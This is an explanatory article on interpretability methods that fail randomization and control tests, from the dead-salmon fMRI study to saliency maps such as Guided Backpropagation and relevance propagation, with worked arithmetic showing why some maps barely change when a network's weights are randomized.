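# Interpretability methods that failed randomization and control tests

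## What randomization and control tests check

An interpretability method takes a trained neural network, and usually some inputs, and produces a description of what the network has learned or how it reaches its outputs. A control test runs the same method where the thing it should detect is absent, for instance on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method produces much the same description there, the original description is poor evidence of what the trained network has learned.

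The best-known experiment of this kind is an MRI scan of a dead salmon, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for brain activity. The usual analysis divides the scanned volume into small cubes, called voxels, and compares each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal at rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared "active", and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

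Testing 8,064 voxels at a threshold of one in a thousand should produce about eight false positives by chance. The analysis also blurs the images slightly, so neighbouring voxels share noise and false positives appear in clusters. Once the team applied the standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxel was significant, even at a lax threshold of 0.25. Every major analysis package included such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. In the fuller journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a blog post on the award the study later won, credits the study with changing how researchers think about multiple comparisons.

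*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for a plausible explanation that a method produces for a random network. The comparison is apt up to a point, but the cause is different, and explaining why requires some background on networks.

### Networks and the missing answer key

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence turned into numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to reduce the network's error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "we specify how models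 learn, but not what they learn". Nobody chooses the individual weights, even in a network that can recognise birds or write essays.

Interpretability methods are meant to fill that gap, and they produce different kinds of output. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image for its importance to the model's output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that reconstructs the activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit, or latent, stands for one concept. A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into a written description.

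Interpretability methods are hard to check because anyone who already knew what the network had learned would not need them. The plausibility of an explanation is a poor substitute for that knowledge. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) cites a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). The network used a strategy from Fourier analysis, which researchers understood only afterwards. An explanation that it carried digits, as a person might, would have sounded sensible but been wrong.

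Researchers can build test cases in which the right answer is known. *Pando* (2026) uses models that learned a known decision tree. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) mixes 3,200 chosen features into artificial activations and tests whether SAEs can recover them. Ordinary models have no such known answer, and there may not be a unique one. Méloux and colleagues hold that the right description of a network depends on what the description is for. A control test doesn't need a right answer for the trained network, only a second condition in which the answer should be different.

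### Why the random network is not a dead fish

Unlike the noise in the salmon's scan, which carried no information about the photographs, a random network's activations carry information about its input, because they are a fixed function of the input and preserve some of its structure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that an image network with random weights, plus one trained layer on top, can reach 4% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with a thousand categories, where guessing would give about 0.1%.

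The structure a method finds in a random network is often real. The result can survive correction for multiple comparisons, and more data will usually make it more significant. The mistake is to attribute the structure to training when it came from the input, the architecture or the method's own fitting. Méloux and colleagues trace these failures to non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the available observations equally well.

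### The kinds of control

The simplest control is to replace some or all of a model's learned weights with random numbers, keep the architecture and inputs the same, and run the method again. If the result clearly changes, the architecture and inputs alone were not enough to produce the original result. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, re-initialized networks block by block from the output downwards, and also one layer at a time, to see which layers a saliency map depended on. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. In one variant they kept the trained embeddings, which turn each token (a word or word piece) into numbers, to isolate what the later layers had learned.

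Shuffling the training labels is a subtler test because the comparison network still learns. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set and trained the same architecture until it fitted more than 95% of them. A network trained this way memorizes its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If a method's output differs between this network and one trained on the correct labels, the output depends at least partly on the relation between images and labels.

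Probes need their own control because they are trained, and may learn a task without relying much on the network's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 used in the part-of-speech task. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe can only memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. High selectivity is evidence against memorization as the explanation for the probe's accuracy on the real task.

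The natural control for verbalizers is to remove the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the question and the text that the target model had read. A verbalizer that only matches this input-only baseline may just be restating the input, while one that clearly beats it is doing more than that.

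The last control leaves the network unchanged but limits what the method can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with one part frozen at random values or kept close to them. One version froze the directions that the latents represent. Another froze the encoder, which largely determines the contexts in which each latent fires. A third let the directions move only slightly from their random starting values. If a fully trained SAE scores much higher than these versions, its score does not come only from trained parts compensating for random ones.

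A null model (the degraded model or baseline that supplies the comparison) can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) searches networks that solve physics equations for concepts that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroys that smoothness, so every concept passed the shuffle test easily. Random networks are harder to beat because they also compute smooth functions. *PhysSAE* therefore compares each trained network with 5 untrained ones and at least 15 trained on other equations. The networks trained on other equations help separate what a network learned about its own equation from what any training would have produced. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brains, similarly describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models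 with them shows what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenization, and fitted readout.

### Invariances

Adebayo and colleagues based the tests on the fact that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or its training data that don't affect the method's output. If a method returns the same output for a network f and an altered network f′, it cannot help with a task that depends on telling them apart, however convincing the output looks. In their example, someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random and retrains the network. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't depend on the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

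The argument disqualifies a method only for particular tasks. Take a network that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input, is (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the gradient. Suppose another method reports only the sizes of the weights. Flipping the sign of w₁ changes the function the network computes but not this method's output. The method can still show which inputs matter, but it can't show whether an input counts for or against a diagnosis.

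An edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in a picture, is the limiting case of a method that is insensitive to the network. It doesn't use the network, so changing the network never changes its output. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a popular saliency method, came close to this behavior. They acknowledged that an output that ignores the weights might still be informative about the architecture. It would then suit only tasks where the architecture is all one needs to know about.

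### How many random networks are enough

A comparison with one random network leaves open how much random networks differ among themselves. Méloux and colleagues turn it into a proper hypothesis test. The researcher picks a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. Then comes a set of B null models, each of which goes through the identical procedure. The p-value is

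p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues used B = 20 random networks in their probing experiments on the language model BERT. If none of them ties or beats the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. A claim at the 5% level therefore requires the trained network to beat all 20, and a claim at the 1% level would need at least 99 random networks.

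Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why the formula needs the added ones. If the trained network were no different from the null models, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. It would therefore rank first by chance with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives. Without the added ones, a first-place result would get p = 0, which no correction for multiple comparisons can repair. In their genetics example, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes yield about 30 genes with p = 0 even when no gene has any effect.

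Testing many layers or latents can also bring back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. A study that tests twelve layers and corrects for this by dividing its 0.05 threshold by twelve needs at least 239 null models before any layer can pass. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one of their models had 73,728 latents each. Testing every latent with the same correction would take about 1.5 million random networks, each with its own SAE, at roughly twelve hours of GPU time each, so in practice the test suits one or a few summary statistics.

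Many control tests use far fewer than twenty random comparisons. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which reads features directly from a language model's activations, compares each of three models with one random counterpart. Qwen 3.5-4B scores 0.801 and its random counterpart 0.608, where chance is 0.5, and the gaps for the other two models are similar. With only one random counterpart per model (B = 1), however, the smallest possible p for each model is 1/2. The result is still believable because the gaps are large, but this assumes that random networks vary little.

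### A failed method or a failed metric

A bad result on a control test can come from a fault in the method or in the score used to support it. The method's output may barely change when the model's learned content is removed. Or the output may change, but the score does not reflect the change.

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random transformers often got auto-interpretability scores close to those of SAEs from trained transformers. (The score measures how well a language model's written description of a latent predicts where that latent is active.) The latents themselves differed. In random networks they tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers. The metric therefore failed to detect a difference that the SAEs had captured. Heap and colleagues also point out that a random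 network still performs a simple computation, which an SAE might be describing faithfully.

Visual inspection can also miss changes in a saliency map. For some methods, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the map after randomizing several blocks of the network, so anyone judging by eye would have called the maps the same. But the rank correlation between the original and new maps, taking account of the sign of each pixel's score, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

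A failed method and a failed metric call for different responses. A method that ignores the model is useless for tasks that depend on the model, and a better metric will not change that. If the metric fails instead, the method may still work, but claims based on that metric lose their support. If the metric was the main evidence for the method, there may be little evidence left that it works.

### Why passing is not enough

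*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) treats the randomization test as "a minimal requirement for faithfulness". An explanation of a model must be sensitive to that model, but many useless outputs are sensitive to it too. For example, a program that scrambled a network's weights into a meaningless string of digits would pass the test, because it would give a different string for every network.

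According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a randomization test should serve only as a pass-or-fail test and cannot rank the methods that pass, because a bigger change after randomization does not mean a better method. Randomizing a network often leaves part of its behaviour in place, for example because skip connections carry information around the randomized layers. A faithful explanation should then stay partly the same, and one that changed completely would have changed more than the network did.

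Méloux and colleagues, who wrote the test for these artifacts, call fixing them "a very low bar" for the field. Beating random networks shows that training affected the result. Other experiments are needed to test whether the network uses the structure and whether the explanation holds on inputs other than those that produced it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, calls for interpretations that predict when a model will generalize, when it will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

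## Guided Backpropagation and the 2018 saliency tests

Most of the saliency methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2018 start from the gradient of a network's output with respect to the image's pixels. The methods differ in what they do with the gradient, and those differences largely explain how each one performed when the network's learned weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation performed worst on this test, although its maps were among the sharpest.

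### Computing the maps

An image classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let S(x) be the score of one class for an image x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which contains one number per pixel. Displayed as an image, this is the basic saliency map. It is usually very noisy. It can also give low values to pixels that matter, because a score that has levelled off barely responds to small changes in the evidence behind it.

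Later methods try to repair these faults. Gradient times input weights the gradient by the brightness of the pixel,

x ⊙ ∂S/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, and averages the gradient along the straight path from there to x:

(x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Its values add up to S(x) − S(x̄), so each pixel receives a share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. SmoothGrad deals with the noise instead. It makes N copies of the image, adds a different random disturbance gᵢ to each, and averages the maps:

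(1/N) Σᵢ E(x + gᵢ).

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over its Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

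ReLU is the function max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Grad-CAM map is a blurry patch over the region that supports the class, because the last layer's grid is coarse. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying this map, pixel by pixel, by the map from Guided Backpropagation.

### One change at each ReLU

Networks also use ReLU internally, after most of their layers. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the class score, layer by layer. Suppose a ReLU unit received the value y on the forward pass and receives the gradient R on the backward pass. To compute the true gradient, the software passes R on if y was positive and passes zero otherwise, because a unit that output zero had no influence on the score.

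DeconvNet, a method from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), looks at R instead of y, and passes R on only if R itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions and called the result Guided Backpropagation. With 1[…] equal to 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, the rules are:

- Gradient: R · 1[y > 0]
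- DeconvNet: R · 1[R > 0]
- Guided Backpropagation: R · 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0]

So Guided Backpropagation is the ordinary gradient calculation with one extra step, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. Four made-up units show the effect:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value y | 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Arriving gradient R | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Gradient passes on | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 |
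| DeconvNet passes on | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues developed Guided Backpropagation because DeconvNet failed to produce sharp images from the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, and DeconvNet relies on a record of where those maxima were. Guided Backpropagation produced sharp images without that record. They argued that negative gradients come from neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study, so blocking those gradients leaves only what supports it.

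The evidence for Guided Backpropagation was the quality of the pictures it produced. According to a figure caption in the same paper, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version". A true gradient measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, but the imputed version has no comparable meaning.

### An early warning

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi studied a family of these backward methods, including one they called DeSaliNet, which applies the same rule at each ReLU as Guided Backpropagation. They pointed out that the picture such a method produces depends on which neuron is being explained, such as the one for "house", and on a record of the forward pass. This record contains which ReLUs were on and, if the network has max-pooling, which positions held the maxima.

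One experiment kept the information recorded during the forward pass fixed and changed the neuron from which the backward pass started. For a photograph of a house, the starting point was first the most active neuron, then another neuron picked at random, then a random positive mixture of all the neurons. In the deeper layers, the resulting images barely differed. An image taken as the network's reason for answering "house" would therefore have looked much the same for some other class.

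They explained this by analogy with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). If all the strengths are replaced with random numbers but the positions are kept, the edges of the image remain recognizable. Similarly, the record of the forward pass stores where activations occurred but not how strong they were.

The maps still had some use. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs, and DeSaliNet, applied to the network VGG-16, labelled 83.3% of pixels correctly. Using the same blob for every photograph reached 79.0%, so the gain was modest. The maps contained some information about where the object was but very little about why the network had chosen one class over another.

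Mahendran and Vedaldi, judging a few images by eye, saw little change for the plain gradient either. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel measured the change on 10,000 ImageNet images by computing the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

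### Randomizing the weights

Changing the class leaves the network intact, whereas Adebayo and colleagues removed what the network had learned. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks, both by eye and by measurement. The fuller paper later that year tested more methods and added the test with shuffled labels.

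The 2018 tests mainly used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five guesses included the correct class for 93.9% of test images. They re-initialized the network block by block in 17 steps and recomputed every saliency map after each step. They did the same with two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). On the digits, the convolutional network had reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected one 98.7%. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

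To compare the maps before and after, they used four measures:

- the rank correlation of the pixel scores with their signs, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order
- the same rank correlation after dropping the signs, so that strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast
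- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges in the two maps

They checked the measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so the measures do not give high values to every pair of maps.

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they randomized more of the network, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, on any architecture or dataset. Randomizing any single layer also left these two kinds of map almost the same. In another test, they took a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays and replaced all of its weights with random ones. The Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained and random networks were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could not have used them to tell whether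 the network had learned anything about bones.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After randomization, their maps still showed the bird, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG measures also indicated similarity, but the signed rank correlation collapsed. Randomization had left the large scores in roughly the same places but scrambled their signs, which a map of absolute values doesn't show. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found a rank correlation close to zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random.

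Two of the results complicate the usual summary of the paper. Grad-CAM passed visual inspection, but it and Guided Backpropagation had the highest SSIM scores, so a researcher using only SSIM would have failed it. The result for Guided Grad-CAM is odd because the method multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, so its output should normally change when the Grad-CAM map does.

Before publication, a reviewer remarked that the paper's Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. In one corner, Grad-CAM gave zero weight, so the product should have been zero, but it was not. The reviewer, whose comments are in the peer reviews that NIPS (2018) put online, also asked whether Guided Backpropagation was implemented correctly. The published paper kept the finding that Guided Grad-CAM does not change, which deserves less confidence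 than its other findings. Mathematical work by Nie and colleagues independently supports the finding for Guided Backpropagation itself.

Later tests on other networks mostly confirm that the plain gradient responds to randomization. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), gradient maps for VGG-16 had a similarity of only 0.19 to 0.42 to the originals, depending on the measure, after the last three layers received random weights. Adebayo and colleagues grouped SmoothGrad with the gradient as a method that responds to randomization, but later results for it are weaker. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on diagnosing crop diseases from photographs of leaves, found that SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier was randomized, and 0.81 after the next block was randomized as well. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only after earlier blocks were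 randomized too. Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 after the classifier alone was randomized. The test covered 40 images and one network, which is enough to show that SmoothGrad's good result in 2018 doesn't carry over to every model.

### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues compared networks trained on correct labels with networks that had memorized shuffled labels, using the same test images for both. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially between the two kinds of network. The Grad-CAM maps also differed, and had more disconnected pieces for the networks trained on shuffled labels.

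Guided Backpropagation's maps did change visibly this time, but for a handwritten 0 they still marked most of the digit's stroke as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. The gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the digit stayed easy to read. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could plausibly mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reproduced the effect with another network, where gradient times input still showed the shape of a 3 after training on randomized data.

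One NIPS reviewer was not fully convinced by the test with random labels. A network that has to memorize images may rely on the same features that would help it classify them, such as the strokes of a digit. Some similarity between its saliency maps and those of a network trained on the true labels could therefore be accurate. This objection is weaker against the test with random weights, since a random network has not learned to use any features.

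### Why multiplying by the input hides the change

Simple arithmetic on a two-pixel image explains the mixed result for gradient times input. In this example, a trained network and a random network both compute S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the input (0, 5), a black pixel followed by a bright one. The trained network has weights (2, 1) and the random network has weights (−1, 0.5).

| | Trained network | Random network |
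|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 5) | (0, 2.5) |
| Gradient times input, scaled for display | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The gradients are clearly different. In the trained network, the black pixel has the larger weight and counts in favour of the class, while in the random network it counts against. Multiplying by the input removes this difference because the black pixel's value is zero. Only the bright pixel is left, and scaling the map to a standard range for display gives it full brightness in both cases. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers here because a linear network's gradient is constant along the path.

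For a linear network, (0, 5) also correctly measures how much each pixel added to the score, since a black pixel contributes nothing in either network. But a viewer can't tell from the picture which of the two networks produced it.

The example also explains the scrambled signs. If the random network's second weight had been −0.5, gradient times input would have given (0, −2.5). A display of absolute values would look the same as before, though the bright pixel would now count against the class. In a real image with thousands of pixels, random weights flip about half of the signs, and the signed correlation disappears. Dark pixels still get small scores and bright pixels can still get large ones, so the object remains visible.

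Adebayo and colleagues tested the effect of multiplying by the input on ImageNet photographs, without using a network. They multiplied the same photograph by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients and compared the products, which resembled each other because the photograph dominated both. A NIPS reviewer thought the deeper fault was that these methods treat the value zero as special. Black means "no ink" in a scan of a digit, so a zero score there makes some sense, but in a photograph of a black dog, the black pixels are part of the dog. Multiplying by the input removes them from the map however the network uses them.

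### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs a different explanation. Nie and colleagues found one by working out what the method computes in a small random network. The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer that sums its outputs into class scores. All its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

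Consider one small patch of the image, y. A filter w responds to the patch with the value w·y, which is positive if the filter resembles the patch more than its negative. A weight V connects this response to the class score. V is also the gradient that arrives at the ReLU on the way back, so the rule for Guided Backpropagation turns it into max(V, 0). The contribution of the patch to the map is therefore the sum, over all filters, of

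max(V, 0) · w · 1[w·y > 0].

With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average value of its terms. Because V and w are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so one can calculate each average separately.

The average of max(V, 0) is c/√(2π), a positive number. For w · 1[w·y > 0], the condition keeps only filters that lean towards the patch. In every direction at right angles to y, these filters point one way as often as the other and cancel out. Along y they all point the same way. What remains is (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖, a scaled copy of the patch. Multiplying the two gives

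(c²/2π) · y/‖y‖.

The method thus puts each patch back in its original place in the image. If the patches have similar overall strength ‖y‖, the result is the whole image, up to a constant. The formula no longer contains the class or the particular values of the weights.

In the same calculation for the plain gradient, the factor is V instead of max(V, 0). Because V averages to zero, the copy of the patch cancels out and leaves random noise, which is an appropriate map for a network that has learned nothing. Guided Backpropagation produces the picture because it sets negative gradients to zero, which prevents this cancellation.

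Small filters also make the image easier to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to recover each patch with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input, so the averaging needs far more units. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse copy of an image reduced to 64 × 64 than a convolutional network with 64 filters. DeconvNet produced only noise in the small random network, but with max-pooling it began to recover the image too.

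The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Trained filters no longer point in all directions equally, so some patches activate none of them and are missing from the visualization. Filters in the first layer often respond to edges, so flat background tends to disappear. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. They argue that it is insensitive to the class because the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, which makes the backward signals from those units nearly identical. They support this approximation with plots from one network but do not prove it.

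Nie and colleagues' analysis implies that the learned weights have some effect on the map, and their pictures confirm it. Guided Backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph in a random VGG-16 but left out some of the background in the trained one. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "no change" in Adebayo and colleagues' paper. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers and left the final fully connected layers random, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. Early convolutional layers affected it more than later ones. The map therefore depends somewhat on which patterns the network detects and hardly at all on the layers that turn those patterns into a decision, which is the step users usually want explained.

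### Edges and architecture

Adebayo and colleagues also proposed an explanation that covers more than one method. A convolutional network's architecture suits images even before training, because it applies the same filters everywhere and combines neighbouring pixels. They noted that a randomly initialized network of this kind can remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts after training on that picture alone. In the earlier workshop paper, they had conjectured that saliency maps mostly reflect low-level features, which the architecture strongly influences with or without training.

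They worked this out for a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up all the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. The value depends only on which of nine neighbouring units are on, so there are at most 2⁹ = 512 possible values for a given filter. In a uniform region the same units are on around every pixel, and the map is flat. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the map changes with it. A random filter will do this as well as a trained one, so even the plain gradient can look like the output of an edge detector.

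In another experiment, the researchers reduced a photograph to its edges and computed the maps again. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those for the full photograph. People would also expect a classifier to rely on an object's edges, so a viewer who sees the outline of a bird in the map may take it as confirmation that the network recognized the bird by its shape.

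The NIPS reviewers had doubts about this comparison. One called the analysis of the simple network "rather hand wavy" and wanted numerical comparisons with real edge detectors. Another pointed out that a single convolutional layer with pooling is more or less an edge detector, so a map full of edges describes it correctly. Nie and colleagues compared Guided Backpropagation on a trained network with a detector that subtracts the value of the left neighbour from each pixel. The images looked very similar at first glance, but only Guided Backpropagation suppressed parts of the background.

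If a saliency method's maps resemble detected edges, that is a reason to run a randomization test, but it doesn't show that the method fails. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced a method with such maps and compared its results for a trained network and a fully randomized one on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation between the two networks' maps was 0.28, and the regions marked as important overlapped by only about 4%. The maps depend heavily on what the network has learned, even though they have the edge-like appearance that made people suspicious of Guided Backpropagation.

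## Relevance propagation and the dispute over the saliency tests

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of saliency methods that, like Guided Backpropagation, replace the true gradient with special rules for the backward pass. Researchers have used it to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf ran the randomization test on LRP and related methods in *When Explanations Lie* (2019), and most of the methods failed. Other researchers doubted that the test was fair.

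### Sharing out the score

LRP treats the class score as a quantity to share out, called relevance. The output unit starts with all of it. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until all of it has reached the pixels. If unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j above it with weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule is

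Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

The fractions for each upper unit j add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance (ignoring the constant bias terms that many networks add).

Suppose a unit with relevance 2 received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three units. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 3, 1 and −2. In a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this rule produces the same noisy map as gradient times input. The z⁺ rule gives cleaner maps by dropping the negative contributions before dividing the relevance, so the three units receive 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which still add up to 2. A more general αβ rule weights the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. The z⁺ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, and the related methods Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use it.

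### Why the later layers stop mattering

The fractions for each layer form a matrix, and multiplying the starting relevance by all these matrices gives the saliency map. Under the z⁺ rule, the matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so every class would get the same picture after software rescales the maps for display.

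A made-up network with two pixels and two units per layer shows the convergence. Each row of the table adds a layer on top, and the splits are the proportions in which each of the new layer's two units divides its relevance between the two units (or pixels) below.

| Layers | Splits in the added layer | Map starting from unit 1 | Map starting from unit 2 | Gap at the first pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
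| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.580, 0.420 | 0.460, 0.540 | 0.120 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.568, 0.432 | 0.508, 0.492 | 0.060 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.526, 0.474 | 0.030 |

In the second row, unit 1 sends 60% of its relevance to a unit whose map gives the first pixel 0.7, and 40% to one whose map gives it 0.4. Unit 1's map therefore gives the first pixel 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. Each new map is a weighted average of the two maps in the row above, so the new maps differ less from each other than those two do.

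Negative shares break this pattern. If every layer had the splits (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the total would stay the same, but the gap would be 2 after one layer and 4 after two.

In a simulation with matrices the size of VGG-16's layers, the product of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers slow this convergence because each unit passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood. Later layers can therefore still brighten or dim whole regions of the map, but they have little influence on the detail inside those regions.

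Sixt and colleagues checked the theory on 200 images with VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and passed both back to the input. For nearly all the modified methods, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In another experiment, they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, without changing the network. The converging methods gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

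The methods that don't converge either keep negative relevance or leave the backward pass unchanged. Basic LRP doesn't converge because it amounts to gradient times input. Neither does DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that they had found the right cause. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM also don't converge, nor do methods such as occlusion that only change the input and measure the output.

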